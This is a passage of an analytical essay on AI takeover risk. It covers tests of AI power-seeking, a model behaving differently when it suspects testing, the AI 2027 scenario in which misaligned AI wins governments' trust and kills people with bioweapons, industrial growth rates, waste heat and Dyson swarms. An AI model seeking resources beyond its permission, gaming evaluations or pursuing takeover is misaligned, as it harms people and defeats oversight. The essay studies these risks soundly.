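A direct test of convergence would vary the goal and keep the opportunities the same, as Turner and colleagues did in theory. Researchers could give a system fifty unrelated goals and access to spare computers it has no permission to use. This would strongly support premise 5 if the system took the computers under most of the goals, took more than the current task needed, and stopped taking them when they became useless. The evidence would be stronger still if more capable systems did this more often, even with clear instructions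 and no encouragement in the prompt.

If increasingly capable systems worked for months with real opportunities to gain power and took only what each task required, that would be evidence against premise 5. However, Omohundro claimed that a drive will be present unless somebody counteracts it, so a low rate of power-seeking in a model trained not to seek power would show that the training works, at least in the situations tested, but wouldn't refute him.

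Good behaviour is also weak evidence if a system knows it is being tested. Bostrom's machine that calculates pi would cooperate as long as cooperation gave it more digits. Suppose a dangerous system would pass some test 95% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. A pass barely changes the odds that the system is dangerous, while a failure multiplies them by five. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 of 1,680 records from the office tasks that a model suspected it was being tested, but a model can have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

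If defenders of the argument expect a dangerous system to behave well in a test, they can't treat its good behaviour there as a sign of danger. They need evidence that a safe system would be less likely to produce, such as worse behaviour when the system believes nobody is watching, or signs of a hidden goal in its internal workings.

The low rates also count less against Tarsney's version of premise 5, whose firmest predictions are about systems that could gain nearly absolute power. No model in these experiments could gain that much power. Researchers can't safely offer a system that opportunity, but they can test whether its behaviour changes as the resources within its reach grow.

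## How fast could machines cover the Earth with industry and computing?

No AI system has yet had the chance to build an industry of its own, so estimates of how fast one could do it come from scenarios, economic statistics and physics.

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Kaveh (2026) calls it a foundational text but rejects its ending. In the scenario's "race" ending, misaligned AI systems win the trust of the American and Chinese governments, which set up special economic zones for them in 2028. The AIs direct human workers through phones and smart glasses, and by the end of that year the zones are making a million robots a month. By early 2030, factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months the factories spread around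 the remaining people, across prairies and icecaps, until the AI decides people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the 2019 documentary *iHuman* that he thought it pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from US government statistics. Binder assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can control robots to do the physical work, but includes no other new technology in the calculation.

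Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry has. The latest full set covers 402 American industries in 2017, so it shows in some detail what it takes to make more of almost anything, including factories.

In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy has 100 machines. Each can make either two tonnes of steel or two new machines a year, and each new machine takes a tonne of steel. If 80 machines make steel, the other 20 build only 40 new machines and most of the steel goes unused. If only 20 make steel, there is enough for just 40 new machines. An even split gives 100 tonnes of steel and 100 new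 machines, so the economy doubles in a year, and no other split does better. Von Neumann's method finds the best split for hundreds of industries at once.

Real economies grow far more slowly because they run out of workers. Nobody builds a second car factory if there is no one to staff it. Americans also consume about four fifths of what they produce rather than investing it. Robots would remove the labor limit because factories can make them.

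Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds the costs one at a time, with every factory running around the clock as in wartime.

| Costs included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 14 months |
| People consume a large part of the output | 26 months |

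The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research.

An economy could sustain these rates only after rebuilding itself around heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to start that fast. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would also run out once the economy had grown severalfold. With solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time would be about 18 months.

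Some tasks might also resist automation. Binder responds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. That would be enough for an economic boom, but covering the planet would take more than 300-fold growth in energy use, so people could be needed for no more than about one task in 300.

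One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy so many goods. Another suggested imagining that you had landed on an alien planet and were building automated factories there. They could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted anything you made. This is a good answer for a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, but a weaker one for an economy that people still control, although countries in an arms race might also build far more than anyone wanted to consume.

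Growth could be faster without any new inventions. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers removing offices, driver's cabs and other things that exist only for human workers, replacing machines built to last for decades with cheaper ones, and returning some industries to older methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when robots are cheap. Together these changes would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

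### Solar panels built to last a year

Energy is the slowest part of this economy to reproduce. A large solar farm today takes about a year to produce the energy used to build it, a period called its energy payback time. Much of a modern panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel could be far flimsier, because after a year it would provide only a tiny fraction of the total power supply.

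Binder has designed a power system on this principle. Its solar panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams.

At a sunny site, the ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. If the film turns a quarter of this into electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, each square metre delivers 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day. Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules, so the film generates as much energy as was used to make it in about 29 hours.

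A power system also needs cables, converters and batteries. With enough storage for the night and a transmission line 1,000 km long, the payback time rises to about 10 days, and the electrical equipment accounts for nearly two thirds of that. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. They waste almost half the electricity, but obtaining iron ore takes hardly any energy.

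The payback time sets a limit on growth, which tightens as the calculation includes more of the costs.

| Included in the calculation | Fastest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the power system | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Waiting time in production and construction as well | 16 days |

The first figure is shorter than the payback time because new panels help to build more panels as soon as they start working.

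The energy needed to build factories matters much more when industry doubles every two weeks than it does in a normal economy. Building an aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules. Over thirty years, the energy used to build the cell would be a tiny share of the total. But when industry grows this fast, most factories are only a few weeks old and have made very little.

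Delays also slow growth. If the economy doubles every 16 days, energy spent on a part 16 days before the panel starts up counts double, because it could otherwise have grown into twice as much energy by then. Most of the solar factories would take two or three weeks to build, and the hottest furnaces up to five, because heating them too quickly would crack their linings.

The result does not depend much on the factory designs. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days before adding any delays. The larger uncertainty is whether the power system would work as designed. Industry does not yet make this kind of two-layer perovskite panel on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year.

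The equipment could fail early and still support fast growth. A system that broke after two months would have produced nearly six times the energy needed to replace it.

Some materials would run short sooner than others. The table compares known reserves (deposits that companies could profitably mine today) with the amount needed to cover all the world's land.

| Material | Share of land that known reserves could cover |
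|---|---|
| Caesium | 1% |
| Iodine | 1% |
| Tin | 8% |
| Nickel | 9% |
| Copper | 19% |
| Iron | 53% |

None of these is a firm limit. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and a different perovskite could probably do without caesium. Binder expects copper to run short only after panels have covered most of the land, but by his figures even the larger estimate of copper resources, which includes deposits nobody can yet mine at a profit, would cover only 28%. Builders would need to use much less copper or switch to aluminium. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes motors and transformers wound with aluminium as about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which most industries could accept. One reader replied that they are larger but typically lighter.

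### From 18 terawatts to 6 petawatts

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. At 40 watts per square metre, covering all the Earth's land would provide about 6 petawatts, or 6,000 terawatts. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(6,000 / 18) ≈ 8.4

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to cover the land |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power and batteries at 2030 costs, 2017 factories | 18 months | 13 years |
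| One doubling a year | 12 months | 8.4 years |
| The best existing and older methods | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 6 years |
| One-year panels, factories as equipment-heavy as today's | 32 days | 9 months |
| One-year panels, lighter factories, with delays | 16 days | 134 days |

The last two rows are limits set by energy alone. They assume that robots, chips and everything else keep up, and that the builders use all their energy for more building.

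The count of doublings is also a little low, because the 18 terawatts include petrol, gas and other fuels, while electricity generation averages only about 3.5 terawatts. Starting from electricity alone, reaching 6 petawatts would take 10.7 doublings, or about 170 days at the fastest rate. The slow start matters more if growth is slow. If the first doubling took four years, the second two years and each later one a year, the 8.4 doublings would take more than 12 years.

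The 6-petawatt estimate assumes that all land is as sunny as a good solar farm site. Antarctica and northern Greenland are dark for months at a time, so the icecaps in AI 2027 would be a poor place for panels. The total would therefore be lower, although halving it would remove only one doubling. Heating of the planet could also stop the expansion sooner.

AI 2027 allows much less time than yearly doubling would take. Power would have to double about every 65 days to grow from 18 terawatts at the end of 2028 to 6 petawatts by the middle of 2030. In the scenario, growth speeds up well beyond one doubling a year, and a 65-day doubling time is within the energy limit. But it is faster than anything Binder finds with existing methods, so the AIs would have to invent and deploy better ones almost at once.

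A leading AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts. All 6 petawatts could run about 8.6 trillion such chips, or roughly a thousand for every living person, but a data centre also has to power other electronics. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows about 12 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, which reduces the total to 4 trillion chips. It also uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a quarter of such a chip's computing power may be enough to match a human brain, though the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. On that estimate, 4 trillion chips would match about 15 trillion brains.

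Computing starts much further behind than energy. According to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026), the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Growing to 6 petawatts would take almost 17 doublings, twice as many as for energy as a whole.

Actual growth is far slower than any rate in the table. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, or about one doubling in five years. At that rate, they would not reach 6 petawatts until about 2105. The agency names slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main obstacles. Robots could relieve some of these shortages by building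 more factories, but nobody has such robots yet, so the projection is poor evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### Would growth keep getting faster?

Each row of the table so far has a fixed doubling time. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, predicts that the doubling time will fall in three overlapping stages as production grows.

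AI systems would begin by directing people, as they do in AI 2027. A worker could wear a camera and microphone and get constant advice, which might make an average worker about as good as the best. Forethought guesses that this would double output per worker, that better-run firms would triple it, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would increase output roughly tenfold with hardly any new machinery.

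Robots would then replace people. In 2022, US factories produced about half the value of their own buildings and equipment, which suggests that they could copy themselves in about two years. Working day and night under better management might cut this to a year. Forethought also estimates that a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months, but lengthens this estimate because the robots would need new factories, not just rented space in old ones. Both methods give roughly a year, which fits Binder's result, though the agreement is not fully independent because Binder helped to suggest one of the methods.

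Very small machines would come last. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. Forethought compares fully developed nanotechnology to animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

These stages are linked because production gets cheaper with experience. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of output. If machines followed this pattern and began with a doubling time of one year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the remaining 2.4 about seven months. All 8.4 doublings would take about five years, compared with more than eight if the doubling time stayed at one year.

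The most optimistic growth curve in Forethought's appendix has robots doubling in less than a second by the time they use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No factory could work that fast, so the curve must fail somewhere, but we can't tell from the data where.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It considers comparisons with fruit flies weak evidence, because anyone can pick a different animal. Epoch AI would rather researchers chose one technology, stated what kind of AI is available, and estimated how long that AI would need to develop it. The only public example it could find was Binder's solar design.

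If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build something in a few years, a billion better ones could too. Such work can therefore be useful even though, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it may seem pointless when nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like. This kind of reasoning has sometimes worked well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, four decades before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

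Even a sound design shows only what could happen. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

### Slow boats, faulty parts and three months per chip

Kaveh thinks that extinction scenarios treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked, with tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh accepts that a superintelligence is possible, but argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught.

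George Hotz, an engineer who blogs as geohot, makes a similar complaint in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026). His company sells a device about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send parts that are wrong, don't meet the specification, or fail after 20 minutes. A boat from China takes three weeks no matter how intelligent the customer is. A chip takes three months to make, and replacing the people involved would not speed that up because they do so little of the work.

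Binder's calculations already include much of the hauling. The solar design assumes that every component travels 1,000 km, which takes about 0.3 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 76 megajoules to make a kilogram of aluminium. The calculations also include the cost of the vehicles. Even if materials waited twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the power system could still double in ten days to a month. A twelve-day wait is shorter than Hotz's three weeks at sea, but a planner who cared about speed would put the factories near the mines.

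The amount of material needed is harder to dismiss. Covering all the land would take about 164 billion tonnes of iron, half of it in the final doubling. At the fastest rate, machines would have to mine, process and deliver 82 billion tonnes in 16 days, which is more than the world's steelmakers would produce in 40 years at today's rate. The model assumes that mines, roads and vehicles grow at the same rate as everything else. It leaves out traffic jams and the difficulty of opening a mine in rock that nobody has surveyed.

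Faulty parts are a much bigger problem for the solar design than for the estimate of yearly doubling. The 2017 tables record what real factories bought, including the parts they threw away, so that estimate already includes an ordinary amount of waste. Nobody has such records for a factory making perovskite film. Hotz could reasonably expect a new product to fail in ways that a bill of materials doesn't show, and finding the faults would take experiments.

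The time it takes to make a chip matters more the faster the rest of the economy grows. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same figure as Hotz, 90 days for an advanced chip. If the economy doubles once a year, it grows by only 19% in that time, so manufacturers can make up for the delay by starting more chips. If it doubles every 16 days, the chips finished today were started when the economy was 1/49 of its present size.

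Binder assumes that AI would cut the 90 days to 30. Even then, the economy would grow almost fourfold during the wait. Wafers spend much of their time queuing for machines, so some reduction seems possible with more equipment, but Binder doesn't explain in detail how to reach 30 days.

A simple formula shows why better machines can't make up for long delays. If machinery could make its own value in new machinery *a* times a year, but each new machine takes *L* years to start working, the growth rate *g* satisfies

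g = a × e^(−gL)

With a one-year delay, machinery that makes twice its own value each year doubles in about ten months. Making it ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only to just under four months. Hotz is therefore right that delays intelligence can't shorten would eventually limit how fast industry grows, though they would still allow growth far faster than today's.

Chips and robots are the largest gap in the 16-day figure. The solar calculation includes simple silicon switches and the machines that lay the panels, but not the AI chips needed to run everything or the long supply chains behind complex robots. Binder acknowledges that chips and robots could grow more slowly than energy and are harder to analyse from physics alone.

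One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not investigated the question in detail and said that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce. Printing the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet machines, which only one company, ASML, makes.

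The price of robots and chips also affects growth more than Binder suggests in saying that a tenfold increase would not matter significantly. In the series' own results, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18 if robots are ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing is required. At that rate, 8.4 doublings would take nearly 13 years instead of about seven.

None of the growth models deals with detection, since they contain no people who might object. Kaveh is surely right that nobody could hide a project of this size. Panels covering 1% of the land would take up an area as large as Mongolia, and anyone with satellite pictures could see them. But the AIs in AI 2027 build their factories openly, with government permission, while investors make fortunes, and keep only the biological weapons secret. Binder also expects some country to allow an automated economy even if others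 forbid it, because the profits and military advantages would be so large.

The faster the industry doubles, the less time people would have to stop it after noticing it. Going from 1% of the land to all of it takes 6.6 doublings. If it doubled every year, governments would have more than six years to cut off the chip supply or shut down the factories. If it doubled every 16 days, they would have about three and a half months.

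## What would that much industry do to the climate and to living things?

In AI 2027, an AI kills people with biological weapons. An industry that covered the land could also kill people as a side effect, by heating the planet, taking over farmland or blocking sunlight.

### The heat balance

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A chip that draws 700 watts warms its surroundings as much as a 700-watt heater. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. Its temperature settles where the heat going out matches the heat coming in:

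238 + q = σT⁴

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, day and night. If industry adds q watts per square metre, the Earth warms until it radiates as much heat as it receives. Its temperature is then given by σT⁴ = 238 + q, where T is in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. With no added heat, T is 254.5 kelvins, or about −19 °C. This is the Earth's temperature as measured from space. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat.

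Solar panels covering all the land would deliver 6 petawatts of power. If machines released that much new heat, it would average 11.8 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface and raise the Earth's temperature by 3.1 degrees.

The ground would probably warm by much more, because warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and, with these feedbacks, eventually warms the surface by about 3 degrees. The machines would add three times as much heat, which might cause about 9 degrees of warming if the feedbacks grow in proportion.

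This warming would take time because the sea absorbs so much heat. Heating the air and the top 70 metres of the sea at 11.8 watts per square metre would warm them by less than 2 degrees in the first year. An industry that doubled every 16 days would finish covering the land before most of the warming happened. MIRI suggests that machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable in a few months, but doing that with heat alone would take far more power. Warming the same air and water by 12 degrees in three months would take about 166 petawatts.

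Today's industry is far below this level. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put its direct heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added.

### New heat and borrowed sunlight

The amount of new heat depends on where the energy comes from. Uranium in the ground and deuterium in the sea would otherwise keep almost all their energy for billions of years, so all the energy released by nuclear power is new heat. A fission plant also releases about two units of heat on site for every unit of electricity, so supplying 6 petawatts of electricity would add about 18 petawatts of heat in total. Power beamed down from space also adds new heat, since that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

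A solar panel on the ground uses sunlight that was already arriving, but a dark panel still adds heat because it reflects less of that light back to space than the ground does. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, in the ideal case, perfect panels on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight add 0.3 watts of new heat for each watt of power. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) overlooks this heat when it calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for computing on the grounds that the sunlight was already arriving.

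Real panels do worse, because they absorb a lot of sunlight that they don't turn into electricity. At a sunny site that gets 200 watts per square metre, Binder's film would deliver 40. The table shows how much more heat the site would absorb than before if the film reflects 10% of the light. This includes the heat that the electricity later becomes.

| What the panels cover | Share of sunlight it reflects | New heat for every 40 watts of electricity |
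|---|---|---|
| Dark forest | 12% | 4 watts |
| Average land, including snow | 25% | 30 watts |
| Pale desert | 40% | 60 watts |

With the average figure, covering all the land with panels would add about 4.5 petawatts of heat, or 8.8 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The true number would be somewhat lower, since air and clouds would have absorbed part of the reflected light anyway. So solar power would cause less warming than the same amount of nuclear power, but at this scale it would still be dangerous. In a pale desert, the panels would add more heat than they deliver in electricity. Builders could reduce the warming by choosing dark ground or making other surfaces white.

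### Boiling the oceans

People who discuss superintelligence sometimes talk about AI "boiling the oceans". This could happen through a runaway greenhouse effect. As a planet warms, water vapour blocks more of the infrared radiation from the ground. Eventually only the upper layers of the steamy atmosphere radiate to space, and their temperature hardly changes as the ground gets hotter, so the planet's heat loss reaches a limit. If the planet takes in heat faster than this limit, it keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated.

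*The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) puts this limit on outgoing heat at around 300 watts per square metre. It concludes that carbon dioxide emissions alone are unlikely to cause a runaway, because they warm the surface without greatly increasing the sunlight absorbed. Waste heat, by contrast, adds directly to the heat the planet must radiate. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated by tides, treats heat released inside a planet as equivalent to absorbed starlight.

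Published estimates of the ceiling range from 276 watts per square metre, in work cited by *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025), to 310. With a commonly used value of 282, the Earth is 44 watts per square metre below the ceiling, so a runaway would begin at about 22 petawatts of new heat. Across the full range of estimates, it would begin at 19 to 37 petawatts.

A runaway greenhouse might take less heat. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) uses a three-dimensional climate model in which the runaway starts when average incoming sunlight rises from 341 to 375 watts per square metre. If the Earth kept reflecting 30% of sunlight, it would absorb 24 watts more per square metre, or 12 petawatts over the whole planet. In the model, clouds get thinner as the planet warms and let in more sunlight. The comparison is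 rough because machines' heat would not be spread around the planet as sunlight is.

Panels on land would not add enough heat to reach even the lower figure, but fusion could. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that fusing all the deuterium in the sea would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, enough to boil the oceans about 4,000 times. At 6 petawatts, boiling them once would still take about 20,000 years, even if no heat escaped.

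People would be in danger long before that. Balbi and Lingam take three danger points from earlier research. The table shows how much new heat it would take to reach each one, first using their simple formula and then assuming feedbacks amplify the warming as they do for carbon dioxide.

| Surface warming | Expected result | New heat, simple formula | New heat, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | Possible global collapse of biodiversity | 10 petawatts | 4 petawatts |
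| 12 degrees | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 22 petawatts | 8 petawatts |
| 42 degrees | The planet gradually loses its water to space | 88 petawatts | A runaway could start first |

Together with climate feedbacks, covering the land with solar panels would warm the planet past the first danger point, though this might take decades.

### How long could energy use keep growing?

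Balbi and Lingam estimate how long any civilisation could keep increasing its energy use on one planet. They assume that energy use grows by a fixed percentage each year and that all of it becomes heat. They start the planet at the cold outer edge of the zone where water stays liquid, which gives it the most room to warm. Even so, with growth of 1% a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable in less than a thousand years.

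Balbi and Lingam's model leaves out most of the climate system. When they tested their formula on heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while detailed simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54. They think their time estimates are more likely to be too long than too short.

When growth is exponential, errors of that size matter far less than the growth rate. Even if machines released only a tenth as much heat for each unit of energy, growth of 1% a year would cancel the improvement in about 230 years. Getting from today's 18 terawatts to the 10 petawatts in the first row of the table takes just over nine doublings, which is roughly 640 years at 1% a year but about nine years if industry doubles every year.

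In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI, whose power demand has recently grown by about 15% a year. They define a "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C, and find that 15% annual growth would reach it in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that people would be unable to live on Earth long before then.

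The 67 years is also too long because the added heat would by then be about 440 petawatts, some twenty times what a runaway would probably need. Stopping the calculation at 22 petawatts gives 47 years. But Nachtrieb and Smith start from the world's entire energy use and assume all of it grows at AI's rate. If only data centres grew at 15%, starting from their present 55 gigawatts, they would take about 86 years to reach 22 petawatts.

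### Land and living matter

Losing farmland would probably kill people sooner than heat would. Farms and pasture occupy about a third of the world's land, and the world's grain stores would last only a few months. If construction covered the fields in a single season, most people would starve while the oceans were still absorbing the extra heat.

Building on the sea instead would avoid much of the warming, because floating panels would absorb hardly any more sunlight than the dark water they cover. But they would shade the plankton that carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis and feed most sea life.

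Machines could also use living things as fuel. All life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, or about 35 years of the world's present energy use. That could be a valuable supply for an industry that was just starting, but an industry that used 6 petawatts would use it up in 38 days. Coal would be a better fuel for building quickly, since by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures the world's coal resources contain almost thirty times as much energy.

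Human bodies would be of very little use to a superintelligence. All eight billion contain only enough energy to supply 6 petawatts for about ten minutes. Yudkowsky is right that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else, but they have more to fear from losing their land and climate.

Living matter could also serve as building material. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considers tiny machines that eat living things to copy themselves, and lists their heat output among the limits on their speed. He assumes that processing a kilogram takes about 100 megajoules, several times what burning it would release. Processing all the dry matter in living things would then release as much heat as a 6-petawatt source does in seven months, and machines that worked faster would heat the planet faster.

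### Collectors around the Sun

Even if builders left the Earth's surface alone, they could take its sunlight by building a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how automated machines could build one by taking Mercury apart.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to surround the Sun with solar collectors starts with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as useful energy, and machines use a tenth of that to throw material into space. Half the material is suitable for mirrors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre, and it takes five years to turn it into working collectors. Under these assumptions, one square kilometre of collectors provides enough energy in five years to launch the material for nearly 700 more square kilometres. Six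 such rounds are enough to surround the Sun. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

Those last four years look too short, because Mercury has a heat limit too. If even 1% of the energy needed to lift the planet's mass became heat on its surface, removing everything in four years would raise the surface to more than 2,000 °C, which would melt the rock and probably the launchers. Keeping the surface below about 700 °C would make the job take more than a century. Thinner mirrors would largely solve this. *Welfare biology and AI* notes that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with struts to support it, would need less than a hundredth as much material.

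A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would leave the Earth in darkness. According to *Welfare biology and AI*, people would notice almost nothing for 27 years, sunlight would fall by a few percent in the 28th, and most of the rest would disappear in the final two or three years. Photosynthesis would stop. The essay also predicts that the surface would cool towards the temperature of deep space, but this seems wrong, because the collectors would heat up and emit infrared radiation. If they emitted two thirds of the Sun's output as infrared, the Earth would still absorb about 227 watts per square metre. The ground would probably settle at around −20 °C, which people could survive with heating but which is too cold for growing food.

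Collectors further out would overheat the Earth instead. Shaikh, in *Kardashev’s Curse?*, reports a model in which a complete swarm near the Earth's orbit warms the planet by 140 degrees. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels only if the sphere extended beyond our orbit. A partial sphere at about twice our distance from the Sun could produce 4% of the Sun's power as electricity while warming the Earth by less than 3 degrees. If they had any reason to, builders closer to the Sun could also leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose only a tiny amount of energy.

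### Would heat drive computing off the planet?

*Welfare biology and AI* argues that once demand rises much above today's energy use, physics will force computing into space, whatever the AI prefers. This is right in the long run, but the limit is further away than the essay implies. A runaway greenhouse effect would probably take about a thousand times today's energy use. Chips could also do more computing for the same heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) says that today's logic operations typically give off 100,000 times the theoretical minimum heat.

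Space has room for more computers, but cooling them there is difficult. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so they need large radiators. At room temperature, a flat radiator that emits from both sides needs just over a square kilometre per gigawatt of heat. Zhu and Zhu add that launches release heat on Earth, so an orbiting data centre has to run long enough to make up for it.

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules per kilogram. If launchers used twenty times that, and each kilogram of equipment produced 100 watts in space, the equipment would generate as much energy as its launch used in about five months. A builder whose industry doubled once a year would then have good reason to move into space early. But Binder's power system on the ground would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days, so a builder that wanted to grow as fast as possible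 would probably fill the Earth first.

Heat would also harm people before it stopped machines from working. Many chips run reliably at 80 °C, while a few hours in very humid air at 35 °C can kill a healthy person. A superintelligence that powered its industry with sunlight would have its own reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect, since thick clouds of steam would dim its solar panels, but one that used fusion would not. A superintelligence might therefore move its computers into space to escape the heat only after the Earth had become too hot for people, unless it was willing to accept some delay to prevent that.

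## Would a superintelligence have any reason to spare people?

A superintelligence might be able to keep the Earth habitable by delaying its plans somewhat. Whether it would do so depends on how much it would lose by waiting and whether it cared about people at all.

### If it did not care at all

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would still not leave us alone, because it could use the energy in living things to do everything else faster. Soares says, from memory, that burning the living things on a square metre would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land, where living things hold roughly 130 million joules per square metre and sunlight provides 10 to 17 million joules per square metre a day.

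Soares points out that the AI can use the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. People often reply that living things hold very little energy by comparison, but the AI still gains from using them whenever they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. Even if it ignored them, it could kill them by surrounding the Sun with collectors.

Soares also thinks that the AI would want to stop people from building a rival, and that killing them sounds much easier than watching everyone closely enough. A commenter replied that each person could have several superintelligent guards, which need not use much more energy than the person. Even at a kilowatt per person, guarding eight billion people would take 8 terawatts, or about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that already controlled the Solar System could easily supply that, but one still fighting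 for control could not spare it, because it is nearly half of the world's present energy use.

Soares doesn't find it reassuring that people haven't killed all the cows. We keep cows partly because we can't yet take one apart and turn the pieces into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare us too, but Soares doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

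### The price of a little sunlight

Some people who want faster AI progress argue that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky answers them in an essay called *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He calculates how much a builder would give up by leaving a gap in its collectors for us. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

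(R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million km. The builder would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income.

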